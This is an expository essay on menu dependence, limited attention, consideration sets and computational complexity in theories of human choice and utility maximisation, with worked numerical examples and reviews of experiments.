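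The attraction effect is therefore a counterexample to the claim that people always give an option the same value whatever the other options are. It is poor evidence that decoys can steer shoppers in general. However, people outside laboratories also use tables of numbers to choose phone contracts and insurance policies, and the effect may well matter more there than when they choose fruit.

### Dividing by the total

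Another kind of menu dependence could come from the way the brain represents value. Glimcher, in *Efficiently irrational*, argues that neurons signal the value of an option relative to the values of the others, by a calculation called divisive normalisation. Researchers first used this equation to describe how neurons in the visual system respond to brightness. In its simplest form, the signal for option i is

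s_i = v_i / (M + v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n),

where v_i is the option's value, M is a constant, and the sum includes every option on the menu. (The full version can weight the options differently and raises each value to a power, which changes the shape of the curve.)

Suppose a customer values tea at 10, coffee at 8 and juice at 5, and M is 2.

| | Value | Signal with tea and coffee | Signal with all three |
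|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 10 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 10/25 = 0.40 |
| Coffee | 8 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 8/25 = 0.32 |
| Juice | 5 | | 5/25 = 0.20 |

Adding juice weakens the signals for tea and coffee, but it doesn't change their order. The formula divides every value on the menu by the same positive number, so the option with the highest value always has the strongest signal. A customer who picked the option with the strongest signal would order tea from both menus, so nobody could tell from her choices that normalisation had taken place.

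It affects choices only if the signals are noisy. If each signal follows a bell curve around its average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, then with two drinks tea's average lead is 0.10, and she orders tea about 76% of the time and coffee 24%. With three drinks the lead shrinks to 0.08 while the noise stays the same, so she orders tea about 69% of the time, coffee 27% and juice 4%. Adding juice has made her more likely to order coffee, which violates regularity. If the signals for tea and coffee had stayed at 0.50 and 0.40, juice could only have taken orders from both.

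A longer menu makes the choice even less reliable. If the café adds 18 drinks worth 5 each to the original tea and coffee, tea's lead falls below 0.02, and its signal beats coffee's only about 55% of the time. Quanta Magazine's *The Neuroscience Behind Bad Decisions* describes a similar pattern in an experiment by Glimcher and collaborators. Participants always chose their favourite chocolate bar from a set of three, but sometimes chose another from a set of 20. When the researchers then removed every bar except the favourite and the one chosen, participants wondered why they hadn't picked their favourite.

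Random errors become more common when there are more wrong options to choose, so mistakes on long menus are not enough to establish divisive normalisation. The test is how fast performance declines as options are added, and Glimcher reports that divisive normalisation fits this decline significantly better than traditional random utility models do.

This kind of menu dependence differs from the attraction effect. In the example, coffee gains because it is second best, and it would gain just as much from any other drink worth 5, whether or not that drink resembled coffee. The simple formula also can't make coffee more popular than tea, because tea always has the stronger average signal. Glimcher acknowledges that the basic model can't produce clear reversals of preference. Versions that normalise each attribute separately, or normalise in two stages, can, but researchers still have to establish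 whether these versions are plausible.

In the simple version, the customer's values of 10, 8 and 5 never change, and only the signals she uses to choose depend on the menu. Someone who holds the mentalist reading of utility could accept this and say that she has a stable utility function but only noisy access to it.

### Is the imprecision worth it?

Glimcher thinks the errors are worth accepting because rescaling the signals to suit the options at hand makes better use of a neuron's limited range of firing rates. If a neuron used a fixed scale that covered everything from a chocolate bar to a car, all chocolate bars would produce nearly the same firing rate, and noise would make them hard to tell apart.

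More neurons or more spikes could reduce the noise, but they would use more energy. The brain uses about 400 of the roughly 2,000 kilocalories that a person eats in a day. Glimcher estimates that a brain with ten times the precision and capacity would need 3,600 more, nearly tripling the food a person needs. Better choices would be unlikely to make up for that. He concludes that evolution has favoured efficiency over perfect consistency, and cites mathematical work in which the best trade-off between information and energy use leads to equations of the divisive normalisation type.

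The same reasoning predicts that people should adjust to what they have recently been offered, and M represents this adjustment in the formula. In one experiment, hungry people stated the most they would pay for each of 30 snacks. They then bid repeatedly on only their ten favourites or only their ten least favourites, before bidding on all 30 again. Their bids were lower than before after the favourites and higher after the least favourites, by about 10%. The difference wore off over dozens of further bids. A utility function over snacks can't explain why someone would pay more for the same snack after a run of snacks they like less.

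The efficiency argument is weaker than this result. It depends on what the brain is trying to achieve, and Angela Yu, a theoretical neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that vision has to recover as much information about the world as possible, whereas a decision is supposed to lead to something the person will enjoy. Researchers also don't agree on how to measure which information is redundant when someone chooses a house. And even if a calculation shows that some imprecision is worthwhile, it doesn't show that people have the right amount of it.

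Experimenters also disagree about whether an unchosen third option has the predicted effect. Glimcher calls this the more controversial part of the evidence. One study gave similar but not wholly consistent results, and another initially failed to find the effect in people. He cites a reanalysis of the second study's data in which most participants did show the effect, though more weakly than expected. Glimcher helped to develop the theory, so he is not a neutral judge of this evidence. The effects of long menus and recent offers have better support than the effect of a single extra option.

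### Prospect theory

Menu dependence might be real but too small to matter for prediction. To find out, we need to compare theories that allow it with the best theories that don't. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the main rival to expected utility among theories that don't allow it.

Oppenheimer and Kelso describe two main changes that prospect theory makes to expected utility theory. First, people value gains and losses from a reference point instead of final sums of money. The value curve flattens as gains or losses grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. Second, people give too much weight to unlikely events and too little to very likely ones.

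The first change explains why people choose differently when the same final sums appear as gains or as losses. Suppose a gain of x dollars is worth √x, a loss of x dollars is worth −2√x, and probabilities are left unadjusted for now. A sure gain of $100 is worth 10, while an even chance of gaining $200 is worth ½ × √200, or about 7, so the person takes the sure gain. A sure loss of $100 is worth −20, while an even chance of losing $200 is worth ½ × −2√200, or about −14, so the person gambles.

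The change to probabilities can explain Allais's gambles. Write w(p) for the weight that a person gives to probability p, v for the value of a prize, and let v($0) be 0. Preferring gamble 2 to gamble 1 requires

[1 − w(0.66)] · v($2,400) > w(0.33) · v($2,500),

and preferring gamble 3 to gamble 4 requires

w(0.33) · v($2,500) > w(0.34) · v($2,400).

Under expected utility, these cannot both hold, because 1 − 0.66 = 0.34. With weights, they can both hold as long as w(0.66) and w(0.34) add up to less than 1, meaning that two probabilities that add up to 1 get less combined weight than certainty does.

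Kahneman and Tversky's theory has also needed revision. People overweight unlikely events much more when the outcomes are extreme, so in 1992 Tversky and Kahneman replaced the weights on separate probabilities with weights on cumulative ones, such as the chance of winning at least $100. Gamblers also take more risks with money they have just won from a casino than with money they brought. This led the economist Richard Thaler to suggest that people keep separate mental accounts, each with its own utility curve.

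Prospect theory departs from expected utility, but it still values each gamble independently of the others on offer. For a given reference point, each gamble has one fixed value, and the theory predicts that a person will choose the gamble with the highest.

### Ten thousand gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, tested whether fixed values predict people's choices well enough. They collected choices online for nearly ten thousand pairs of gambles, far more than earlier experiments had used. They trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to predict how often people would choose each gamble.

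Their work is useful here because they restricted the networks in different ways. One kind had to follow expected utility theory but could learn any utility curve. Another had to follow prospect theory but could learn its curves for both value and probability. A third could calculate the value of a gamble in any way that used only that gamble's own prizes and chances. The last kind could use information from both gambles, so the value of one could depend on the other.

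Prospect theory predicted better than expected utility, and the network with fixed values did somewhat better still. The context-dependent network was clearly the best. The fixed-value network could learn any fixed valuation, so a badly chosen formula can't explain why it did worse. Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that predicted almost as well as the best network. It has two curves for value and two for probability, and it mixes them in proportions that depend on the pair of gambles.

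This is strong evidence that a context-dependent rule predicts the group's choices better than any set of fixed values for the gambles. It is less clear whether this holds for each individual, because the networks predicted the share of people who chose each gamble. Suppose gamble X pays $10 on heads and gamble Y pays $11 on heads. Nearly everyone prefers Y to X. Yet against a sure $5, X might attract 50% of people and Y 52%, since most cautious people would refuse both. A single scale with a fixed amount of noise can't predict both results, because Y would have to be far above X to explain the first and barely above it to explain the second. A network that takes both options as input can fit both results. But every person in this example could have a fixed ranking, as in the similarity effect. Some of the advantage of context dependence may therefore come from averaging over people who disagree.

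### Prediction without a utility function

Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, further trained Meta's language model Llama on written records of 160 psychology experiments, including many on choice. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next action from a description of the experiment and what the participant has done so far. For participants it had not been trained on, it predicted better than psychologists' specialised models in almost every experiment.

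The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and other critics deny that this makes Centaur a model of the human mind, because it can reproduce strings of digits far longer than people can hold in memory. A system without that limit can't be getting its answers the way people do, even where the answers match. Binz and colleagues can reply that good predictions are still useful, for example to show psychologists what their simpler theories have missed.

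Nobody can read a utility function off Centaur, but that doesn't show that people lack one, because a program that had learned to imitate a perfect utility maximiser might be just as unreadable. Finding something like a utility function inside Centaur wouldn't show that people have one either, for the reason the critics give.

Predictive success matters on the as-if reading. Friedman and Savage asked to be judged by predictions alone, so they could not object that a network lacks insight into how people decide. If it predicts the same class of decisions better than a utility function does, it is the better hypothesis for that class by their standard. They could still prefer a utility function for new situations, where a model trained on old experiments may fail, or because one curve is much easier to check and apply than billions of adjustable numbers.

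We can't tell from Centaur's overall score how much of its advantage, if any, comes from menu dependence. Some could come from using a participant's earlier answers or recognising common mistakes. Peterson and colleagues could isolate how much assuming fixed values reduces predictive accuracy because they compared networks that differed in what they could take into account. A similar test of Centaur would need a second version that had to value each option without any information about the others.

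## Where do the options come from?

In the experiments with gambles, beers and chocolate bars, the researchers supplied the options. A ballot that lists three candidates for club treasurer also supplies the options, so a member only has to compare three people. If the club hands out blank slips instead, she can name any of its 200 members, but she first has to think of one.

A member's utility function over all 200 members would determine which of any two she prefers, but not which names come to mind. Two members with the same preferences could write down different names because one of them happened to chat with a retired accountant last week.

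The critic who argued with Tim Tyler about the human genome in 2012 touched on this problem. If a person's utility function needs a million billion operations to compare two possible worlds, the critic said, "Good luck using it to process different choices for a write-in problem." Besides the computation each comparison requires, the chooser has no list of things to compare. Most everyday decisions are like write-in problems, since nobody gives us a list of everything we could cook for dinner, say to a friend or do with a free afternoon.

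### Stopping at good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon distinguished the alternatives open to a person from the smaller set she "considers". He suggested that people often examine alternatives one at a time and take the first satisfactory one, a process economists now call satisficing. An option is satisfactory if it meets a standard called the person's aspiration level.

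Suppose a woman is looking for dinner on a street with three restaurants, and reads each menu as she passes. She would rate the noodle bar 5 out of 10, the pizzeria 6 and the bistro 9, and she will accept anything rated 6 or higher. If she walks from the station, she passes the noodle bar and eats at the pizzeria, without reaching the bistro. If she walks from her office at the other end of the street, she reaches the bistro first and eats there. The restaurants, her ratings and her standard are the same in both cases, so only the order in which she reaches the restaurants can explain the different choices.

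An observer could easily misread her. Suppose she always comes from the station, and on some nights one of the restaurants is closed.

| Open | Where she eats |
|---|---|
| Noodle bar, pizzeria | Pizzeria |
| Noodle bar, bistro | Bistro |
| Pizzeria, bistro | Pizzeria |
| All three | Pizzeria |

These choices fit a ranking perfectly, with the pizzeria first, the bistro second and the noodle bar last. On the as-if reading, she maximises a utility function, and the observer can use it to predict where she will eat. On the mentalist reading, that function is wrong, because she likes the bistro best. The predictions also fail once she starts walking from her office.

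Simon's own example was someone selling a house, who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. But Simon argued that she may never get to choose between the two offers, because she may have to accept or refuse each one before the next arrives.

Satisficing is sometimes a way of maximising. Simon showed that a seller's best acceptance price on any day equals the price she can expect if she doesn't sell that day and sets her later acceptance prices optimally. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, is equally likely to be $14,000, $16,000 or $25,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. She can expect $18,333 on the last day, so on the second day she should refuse anything less. With that rule, she can expect $20,556 if she doesn't sell on the first day, so she should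 refuse anything below that on the first day. She will get $22,037 on average, compared with $20,259 if she takes the first offer above $15,000, or the last offer if none is above $15,000.

But to find these prices, she has to know how likely each offer is on every later day. Simon's main point was that people generally don't know this, or what it would take to find more alternatives. A seller who doesn't know these things can start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers come in. More generally, he suggested that people raise their aspirations when they easily find satisfactory options and lower them when they don't.

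Satisficing makes a definite prediction when the options arrive in a definite order, as they do for the house seller, but not when a person has to search her own mind for them. Simon pointed out that a chess player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for another. If there are two, we can't predict which he will play without a theory of the order in which he examines moves, and Simon didn't have one.

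### The first idea

Psychologists have since tried to provide such a theory. Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, proposed that people in a familiar situation tend to think of good options early and can do well by choosing the first one. They tested this on handball players in a realistic game situation and found that search strategies that produced fewer options led to better and more consistent decisions.

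If they are right, practice shapes the order in which a player thinks of options, whereas the order of the woman's search depends on the direction from which she happens to enter the street. Good options tend to come to mind early, so a player who stops early loses little, and one who keeps thinking mostly adds worse ideas. *When to blink and when to think* reports a later study of 54 handball players, in which those who preferred intuition made faster and better choices than those who preferred to deliberate. The experts were also more intuitive than the other players, so some of this advantage may reflect skill.

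Chess is a better test because experts and computers can judge the quality of a move. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy and colleagues (2022) showed positions to 34 players and asked them for a quick choice, then any other moves worth considering, and finally the best move. Players thought of about three moves per position. On average, the first was better than the second, and the second was better than the third. Weaker players chose better when they had more time, but masters did just as well without it.

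In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 92 players, most of them weaker than the masters. These players' first moves were not clearly better than their later ones, although their quick choices were no worse than their considered ones. People seem to need a great deal of practice before their first idea is reliably their best. However, both experiments used the same four positions, and one of those had six good moves, so later ideas could easily be as good as the first.

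### What we like and what we need

Experience can also bring the wrong options to mind. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) distinguish an action's stored value, an estimate of how good it has usually been ("steak is good"), from its present value, an estimate of how good it would be on this occasion ("steak is bad tonight because the guest is vegetarian"). They propose that stored values determine which options come to mind, and that people then use present values to choose among those options.

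To separate the two, they asked people to imagine having just had dental surgery and needing to avoid seeds, chewy food and moist food. People had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner, then listed every food that had come to mind and rated how much they liked it in general and how well it suited the situation. Of the foods that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint of the scale for general liking, but only 49% for suitability. Of the foods people chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability.

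Morris and colleagues repeated the study and also asked people how often they ate each food. General liking predicted which foods came to mind better than frequency did, which suggests that the effect of liking isn't only a result of people eating their favourite foods often.

To control the values of the options more closely, the researchers taught people new ones. Participants first made 132 choices between months of the year, where each month was worth between 1 and 12 points. February might be worth 7. Then they had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The best answer is May. The researchers emphasised that the points no longer mattered, yet months with more points came to mind more often. Once a month had come to mind, its points had no detectable effect on whether people chose it.

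The effect of the points was small. In the first of these experiments, the odds that a month came to mind were about 40% higher if it was worth 12 points than if it was worth 1. When the months carried losses instead of gains, those with the smallest losses were not detectably more likely to come to mind. Other things clearly also affect what we think of, including searching memory for a feature such as "crispy".

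Stored values seem to bring good options to mind even when people are looking for bad ones. Morris and colleagues asked some people which meal they would most want someone to cook for them, and others which they would least want. People looking for a bad meal thought of foods they liked over six times as often as people looking for a good meal thought of foods they disliked. This might be because people know more foods they like than foods they dislike. A version with months, which rules that out, found a difference in the same direction, but it was statistically significant in only one of two rounds of data.

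All these studies rely on people's memory of which options they thought of. Still, they suggest that how much a person usually likes an option affects whether it comes to mind, while how well it suits the present situation affects whether she chooses it. She may pick the most suitable of the three dinners she thought of and miss a more suitable one that didn't occur to her because she doesn't usually like it much.

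Using stored values to choose which few actions to evaluate can be efficient. In one of Morris and colleagues' simulations, an agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action's present value takes 1 unit, and performing an action takes 25. If the agent evaluates every action, it can act only once. If it relies entirely on stored values, it can act 41 times, but it often chooses badly. Unless stored and present values agreed perfectly, the agent did best by evaluating between 2 and 12 actions, starting with those with the highest stored values. These numbers depend on how long evaluating and acting are assumed to take. With only 20 possible actions that each take a long time to perform, evaluating all of them is nearly as good as evaluating a few.

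### Cycles that come from attention

A person's consideration set is the subset of the available options that she thinks about. An economist who ignores it can mistake an oversight for a preference. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives the example of someone who looks only at the first page of search results. She may choose the best item on that page even though she would prefer one on the second.

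They keep the stable ranking and assume that she picks the highest-ranked option in her consideration set. They also assume that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. In symbols, if Γ(S) is the set of options she considers from menu S, and x is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S) = Γ(S without x). They call a Γ with this property an attention filter.

A customer might order tea when a café has only tea and coffee, coffee when it has only coffee and juice, and juice when it has only tea and juice. These choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the drinks fits them if she notices every available drink. But she might miss the tea if the café lists it in small print under coffee and takes down that part of the board when coffee runs out, even though the staff will still make tea for anyone who asks. If she likes tea best, then coffee, then juice, she will order juice when coffee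 runs out because she doesn't realise she could have tea.

| Available | She orders | What she notices if she ranks tea, coffee, juice | What she notices if she ranks juice, tea, coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, juice | Tea | All three | Tea and coffee |
| Tea, coffee | Tea | Both | Both |
| Coffee, juice | Coffee | Both | Coffee |
| Tea, juice | Juice | Juice | Both |

The last column gives a different explanation of the same orders, in which the customer likes juice best but overlooks it whenever coffee is available. We can't tell from her orders which explanation is right, but we can work out that she prefers tea to coffee. When the café removes coffee from the full menu, her order changes from tea to juice. She must have noticed coffee on the full menu, since otherwise removing it would have made no difference, and she still chose tea.

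The general rule is that if a person picks x, and removing y makes her pick something else, she prefers x to y. It can show that she prefers x even when her choices seem to favour y. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a shopper who visits only the first of a supermarket's two aisles. Two bulky products, x and y, never fit in the same aisle, and y goes in the first whenever it is in stock. She sometimes buys y when x is available but never buys x when y is. When the shop stocks x, y, z and t, she buys z. If y sells out, she switches to x, so she prefers z to y. If z sells out too, she switches to t, so she prefers x to z. Since her ranking is transitive, she prefers x to y.

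### Does limited attention explain too much?

Without the assumption about unnoticed options, any choice would fit any ranking, because we could always say that the person noticed only what she chose. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, with the assumption, the theory fits a person's choices from every possible menu exactly when the preferences revealed by their rule never form a cycle.

This requirement is still weak for small menus. With three drinks, the rule can reveal a preference only when a drink is removed from the full menu. Every preference it reveals is then for the drink she chose from all three, so these preferences can't form a circle. The theory therefore fits all 24 possible patterns of choice from the four menus, whereas only six fit a ranking with full attention.

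Akgün and Gerasimou tested the theory on people from a social network for knitters, who chose between patterns for dresses or ponchos. With four dresses, 82 of 277 people made choices that no strict ranking fits. An attention filter could explain 75 of the 82, but it could also explain 37% of simulated people who chose at random. With five ponchos, it could explain all 167 people whose choices did not fit the standard model, and all the simulated random choosers. Akgün and Gerasimou attribute this to the absence of menus with three ponchos, which means the data do not limit what people can be assumed to notice on such menus.

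Their results suggest that many of these people were maximisers who made a few mistakes. For 68% of those who broke the standard model in the dress experiment, and 80% in the poncho experiment, a ranking with some exceptions fitted their choices better than random behaviour plausibly would. None of the attention-filter fits passed the same test.

The theory can also reproduce the attraction effect if people notice the target only when the decoy is present. But it is hard to believe that students would overlook a beer on a list of two. Researchers therefore need evidence about attention that doesn't come from the choices themselves, such as the lists that Morris and colleagues collected. They could use such evidence to establish the consideration set, then check whether one ranking explains what people choose from it.

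An attention filter also can't describe everyone who overlooks things. Someone may miss juice on a board with twenty drinks but notice it on a board with three. Removing drinks she hadn't noticed then changes what she notices, which by definition can't happen with an attention filter. Economists have a separate model for such cases, in which anything a person notices on a long menu she also notices on a shorter one that still includes it.

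### Options nobody had thought of

A customer who overlooks juice may still know that cafés sell it, but someone who is unaware of an option doesn't know that it exists. Masatlioglu and colleagues give the example of a computer buyer who has never heard of a particular model and doesn't suspect that she is missing anything. If the shop withdraws that model, she still considers the same computers, so an attention filter can describe her.

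We can model learning by letting the set of options a person knows about grow. Suppose a commuter knows about the bus and her car, and prefers the bus. She then hears about a cycle path and starts to cycle. Someone who assumed she had always known about all three options would conclude that her tastes had changed. If only her awareness changed, she should still prefer the bus to the car, so she should take the bus when her bicycle is broken. If she drives instead, the discovery has changed how she ranks the bus and the car, and a stable ranking over a larger set of options no longer explains her behaviour.

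This repair predicts what happens after a discovery, but not what she will discover or when. Simon suggested that finding no satisfactory option may lead a person to look for more alternatives instead of lowering her standards. He gave students and friends a problem in which one alternative could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the listed alternatives, and tried to invent new ones that depended less on luck.

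A new option may also have no settled utility for her. As Simon noted, people don't know how much they like cheese until they have eaten it. She may therefore try the cycle path partly to find out whether she likes it, so the value of her first ride includes the value of what she learns.

### Could the set contain every possible action?

A defender of the fixed set can reply that the options existed before the club member started to choose. Whatever she writes on her slip, she writes by moving her hand, so we could define her option set as all the movements her body can make in the next minute, whether or not she thinks of them. Inventing an option then only means noticing a movement that was already in the set.

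Expected utility works well for some kinds of ignorance. Suppose someone has forgotten the four-digit code to her front door. She is physically able to press the right keys, but her failure to do so doesn't mean she wants to stay outside. She thinks each of the 10,000 codes has a small chance of working, and an expected utility calculation can include those chances.

The club member's problem is different. Suppose she writes "Ann" but would have written "Dev" if a friend had mentioned him. She knows Dev well and, if asked, would have said that he would make the better treasurer. The friend's remark changes her choice without changing the set of movements she can make. If utility depends only on the movement, writing "Ann" must have a higher utility than writing "Dev" without the remark and a lower utility with it. With a consideration set, we can explain both choices by one ranking and predict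 that Dev would do better if the club printed his name on the ballot. If she always compared every possible movement, printing his name should make no difference.

Simon mentions a way to keep the larger set. We can treat an alternative she hasn't considered as one that could lead to any outcome. If she also judges every alternative by its worst possible outcome, she will never rank an unconsidered one above a considered one, so choosing from the whole set gives the same result as choosing from her consideration set. But this misdescribes her on the mentalist reading, because she isn't afraid of what Dev might do as treasurer. It doesn't help with prediction either, since we still have to find out which names she has considered before we can apply it.

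The defender could instead treat each option as a whole plan that specifies what the person will do in every situation she might meet. One plan is "write Dev if someone mentions him, and otherwise write Ann". A utility function that ranks this plan highest fits what she does with and without the friend's remark. But like Dewey's 1-or-0 function, a ranking of plans can fit any behaviour, because each person carries out only one plan in her life, so nobody can observe her choosing between the same plans again.

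## Could anyone compute the best option?

Even if someone could list all her options, she might not be able to find the best one, because there can be too many to go through. A hiker choosing from 30 items can take or leave each one, so she has 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, ways to pack her bag. She knows how much each item weighs, how useful it would be and how much weight she can carry, and she wants the most useful load within that limit. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem.

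| Items | Ways to pack | Time at one per second | Time at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 34 years | 1 second |
| 60 | 1.15 billion billion | 37 billion years | 37 years |

A program can compute the best bag in every row by going through all the combinations, discarding those that are too heavy and keeping the most useful of the rest. Lopez-Wild's theorem about computable utility functions allows any finite amount of time, so even 37 billion years would be acceptable, but the hiker has to pack in time to catch a train.

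More computing power adds little, because each new item doubles the number of ways to pack. A thousand computers working side by side could handle only about ten more items than one computer in the same time.

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n² or n³, where n is the size of the problem. An algorithm that takes n³ steps needs 27,000 steps for 30 items and 216,000 for 60, which a computer can do quickly.

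### Why packing is hard, and when it isn't

There are cleverer ways to pack than trying every combination, but nobody has found one that is fast for every bag. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give us fast algorithms for every problem in NP, a huge family of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check. For example, if the hiker asks whether she can carry items worth at least 100 points and the answer is yes, a friend can prove it by showing her one such bag. If the answer is no, there may be no quick way to prove it. *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* uses this asymmetry to compare easy and hard packing problems.

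P ≠ NP is the unproven conjecture that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) cites a 2018 poll in which 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed it.

NP-hardness depends on the worst cases, and many bags are easy to pack. If everything fits, the hiker should take everything. If all the items weigh the same, she should take the most useful ones until the bag is full.

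Even 30 items of different weights are easy for a computer if the weights are round numbers. Suppose each item weighs a multiple of 100 grams and she can carry 10 kg. A program can fill in a table with a row for each item and a column for each of the 100 possible weight limits. Each entry records the best load that uses only the items up to that row and stays within that limit. The program finds it by comparing the best load without that row's item to the item plus the best load of earlier items that leaves room for it. The table has about 3,000 entries. Each extra digit of precision makes it ten times wider, so the method isn't fast for every bag. If she weighed everything to the nearest milligram, the table would need about 300 million entries.

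So even if a task belongs to an NP-hard class, we can't conclude from this alone that people fail at it. We have to test them on particular cases.

### Packing in four minutes

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems on a computer, with two attempts at each and up to four minutes per attempt. The computer added up the weights and values, and participants earned more the closer they came to the best possible value. They found the best load in 37.4% of attempts, with success ranging from under 3% on the hardest problem to 74% on the easiest. Random search would have succeeded about 10% of the time.

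On average, participants tried only 14 different loads, out of about 1,400 that left no room for another item. They seem to have started with a greedy rule, which adds whichever item has the highest value for its weight, and then looked for improvements. Here is a case where the greedy rule fails for a hiker who can carry 10 kg:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 6 kg | 12 | 2.0 |
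| Food | 5 kg | 9 | 1.8 |
| Cooking kit | 5 kg | 9 | 1.8 |

If she follows the greedy rule, she packs the tent and has no room for anything else, so the bag is worth 12. The food and the cooking kit together are worth 18. If she packs the food first and then follows the greedy rule, she gets the best bag, because the tent no longer fits but the cooking kit does. Murawski and Bossaerts measured a problem's complexity by how many items a person must pack first so that following the greedy rule then produces the best bag. People succeeded less often when that number was higher.

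Participants' loads were worth 97.4% of the best possible value on average, compared with 85.3% for a full bag packed at random. A model that assumes perfect maximisation would therefore predict their earnings well, but it would be wrong about what they packed in more than six attempts out of ten. A load's value was also only weakly correlated with the number of changes needed to turn it into the best load (−0.22 on average), so a load worth almost the maximum didn't necessarily contain almost the right items.

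Most of the time participants spent searching came after their loads had stopped improving. Murawski and Bossaerts say this violates the economic principle that people stop when further effort is no longer worthwhile. The extra searching is weaker evidence against maximisation than the success rates are, because participants couldn't tell whether a better load existed, and even those who had found the best one apparently didn't realise it.

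The experiment was small, with twenty people and eight problems, but *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation* cites other recent studies in which computational complexity affected people's effort, response times and performance.

### Many decisions at once

The hiker's bag can't hold every combination of items. But choosing can be just as hard when every combination is allowed, if the value of one choice depends on the others.

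Suppose a host is planning a dinner of 30 dishes and can make each in two ways, such as soup with or without meat and cake with or without nuts. Each guest has two wishes, about different dishes, and will be happy if the host grants at least one. Choosing the menu that pleases the most guests is an NP-hard problem called MAX 2-SAT.

We can turn this into a choice between gambles. A friend will pick a guest at random, and the host wins a prize if that guest is happy. Each version of a dish is a gamble that pays out if it grants one of the chosen guest's wishes, and a second payout adds nothing. If the prize has a utility of 1, the host's expected utility is the share of guests who are happy. So if she could quickly find the best combination of gambles for any dinner, she could quickly solve MAX 2-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP.

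Camara uses this kind of argument to prove a general result about people who make many decisions at once. It assumes that:

- the person maximises expected utility exactly, whatever combination of gambles she faces;
- her thinking time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the menu's description;
- she treats the decisions symmetrically, so that swapping the outcomes of two decisions makes no difference to her;
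- P ≠ NP.

Her utility function must then be a sum with a separate term for each decision:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

With a sum like this, she can make each decision without thinking about the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. An observer therefore could not tell her choices apart from those of a narrow bracketer.

This is a severe restriction. If an investor cares only about her total income from many assets, her utility function can be a sum of this kind only if each extra dollar is worth the same to her as the last. She would then be indifferent between $50 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If she is at all cautious about her total income, she can't always maximise expected utility in a reasonable time.

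Camara also has a version of the result that doesn't assume symmetry, but it needs a stronger conjecture about how long hard problems take to solve. This version allows some decisions to affect each other. For example, someone might work out how much sunscreen and how many winter coats she would buy in each city, and then decide where to live. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing.

To see how much interaction this allows, we can draw a dot for each decision and join two dots unless the utility function splits into two parts, one that ignores the first decision and one that ignores the second. The network's Hadwiger number is the number of dots in the largest fully connected network we can make from it by deleting dots or lines and merging neighbouring dots. Choices are tractable only if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

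### How much do these results rule out?

One objection is that people are not Turing machines, the idealised computers in Camara's proofs. Camara replies in *Tractable Choice* that the results need only the weaker assumption that people can't quickly solve fundamentally hard problems. If someone could, we could use her choices to solve problems in science and industry that no one else has been able to solve.

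Another objection is that the worst case may be rare. Suppose an algorithm takes a minute on 99% of menus and a year on the rest. A sensible person might run it for a minute and, if it hasn't finished, pick something reasonable. Camara agrees that this could be a good way to choose, but points out that it doesn't maximise expected utility, which requires the best choice every time. That is a fair reply, but it means the theorem doesn't rule out people who nearly always maximise.

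Tractability restricts how a person chooses across all the menus she might face, including ever longer ones. The results don't imply that she will choose badly from any particular menu, because she could memorise the best choice from that menu, or from any finite number of menus.

### Doing better by breaking the axioms

Suppose a woman needs one piece of fruit today, and any others will spoil. A shop offers her 20 fruits, numbered 1 to 20, and will roll a twenty-sided die once. For each fruit, she chooses whether to have it delivered if the die shows 1 or if it shows that fruit's own number. Each fruit has a 1 in 20 chance of arriving either way, so if she decides about each one separately, she has no reason to prefer either arrangement and might choose 1 every time. She would then have a 5% chance of getting any fruit, whereas choosing each fruit's own number would guarantee her one. If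 fruit delivered on a 1 were slightly riper, a narrow bracketer, who considers each choice separately, would definitely choose the worse plan.

With a hundred fruits, her chance would be only 1%. Camara, whose own example has two fruits and a coin, proves that the problem goes well beyond narrow bracketing. For many goals, anyone who chooses in a reasonable time and satisfies the expected utility axioms will sometimes get a negligible fraction of the best possible result. This holds even if the utility function that fits her choices isn't her true goal. (The proof assumes a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.)

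She can do better with a greedy rule. She takes the fruits one at a time and picks whichever delivery adds most to her chance of having something to eat. For this goal, the rule is fast and always gives her at least half the best possible chance.

But the rule can make her choices inconsistent. She may choose plan A from the full menu even though plan B was also on it and gave her a better chance. If she were offered only those two plans, she could compare them easily and would choose B. No utility function over plans fits both choices, although her goal stays the same and she has good reason to use the rule. This menu dependence comes from her limited time to think, and it shows that inconsistent choices can be better for a person than consistent ones.

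### Do people make decisions separately?

Tversky and Kahneman gave people two decisions in 1981 and told them to look at both before choosing.

| Decision | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| One | A: gain $240 for certain | B: 25% chance of gaining $1,000, otherwise nothing |
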